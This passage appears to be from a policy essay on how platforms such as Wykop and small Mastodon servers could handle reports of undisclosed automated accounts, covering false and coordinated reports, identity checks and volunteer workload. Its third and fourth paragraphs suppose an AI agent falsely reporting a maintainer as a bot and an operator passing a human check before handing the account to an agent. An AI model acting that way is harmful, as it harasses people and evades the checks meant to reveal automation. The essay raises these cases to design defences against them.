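Users often report content that breaks no rule. Moderators on the Polish platform Wykop receive 30,000 to 60,000 reports a month. According to *BAN-PL* (2023), a dataset built from their decisions, 49% of the reported content complied with the site's policies. Reports of hidden automation would probably be wrong more often, because the reporter has to guess who wrote a post as well as judge what it says. In the experiment with trained social bots, almost half the accounts that participants reported belonged to people.

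Wrong accusations also do harm outside the reporting system. Codeberg has seen people accuse contributors of using a language model to write analyses they had worked hard on themselves. DeVault promises action against users who shame or harass people for using AI. A platform that adds a report option for hidden automation could adopt a similar rule and tell users to report their suspicions privately rather than in the thread.

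Some false reports will be deliberate. Suppose 200 people who dislike a columnist report her as a bot. If enough reports trigger a check that she is human, they can make her scan her face whenever she publishes something they dislike. The platform should send a check only if its own logs support the reports, and it should count reports with no new evidence as a single report. After she passes, it could ignore further bot reports for some months. An operator could exploit that by passing one check and then handing the account to an agent, so a report with new evidence should still reopen the case.

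Agents can misuse the option too. An agent that searches for a maintainer's past work could as easily report that maintainer as an undisclosed bot. The platform should assess the report on its evidence and, if it is false, count it against the agent's operator. The refusal question carries less risk because a "yes" only shows the reviewer where to look, so a dishonest answer doesn't turn a polite message into harassment.

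### Small volunteer-run sites

Wykop has five moderators assess each report independently, which at its volume means 150,000 to 300,000 assessments a month. It sends appeals to moderators who weren't involved in the original decision. A Mastodon server with two volunteers can't get five assessments of each report, and may struggle to find an uninvolved moderator for an appeal. If both moderators were involved in a dispute, they could ask an administrator of another server for an opinion, though that administrator would have no obligation to help.

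Such a server doesn't need the whole table. It could add one rule requiring automated accounts to be labeled as automated and to list an email address that a person reads. The rule would appear in Mastodon's report form. Moderators could write "agent suspected" in their case notes and use the ordinary harassment and spam rules for everything else. A server that doesn't want agents could adopt a rule against them instead.

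During a surge in sign-ups, even this may be too much work. The moderators could close registration for a weekend or accept only people invited by existing members. Both measures turn away some genuine newcomers, but volunteers would not have to judge from two sentences of text whether an applicant is a person.
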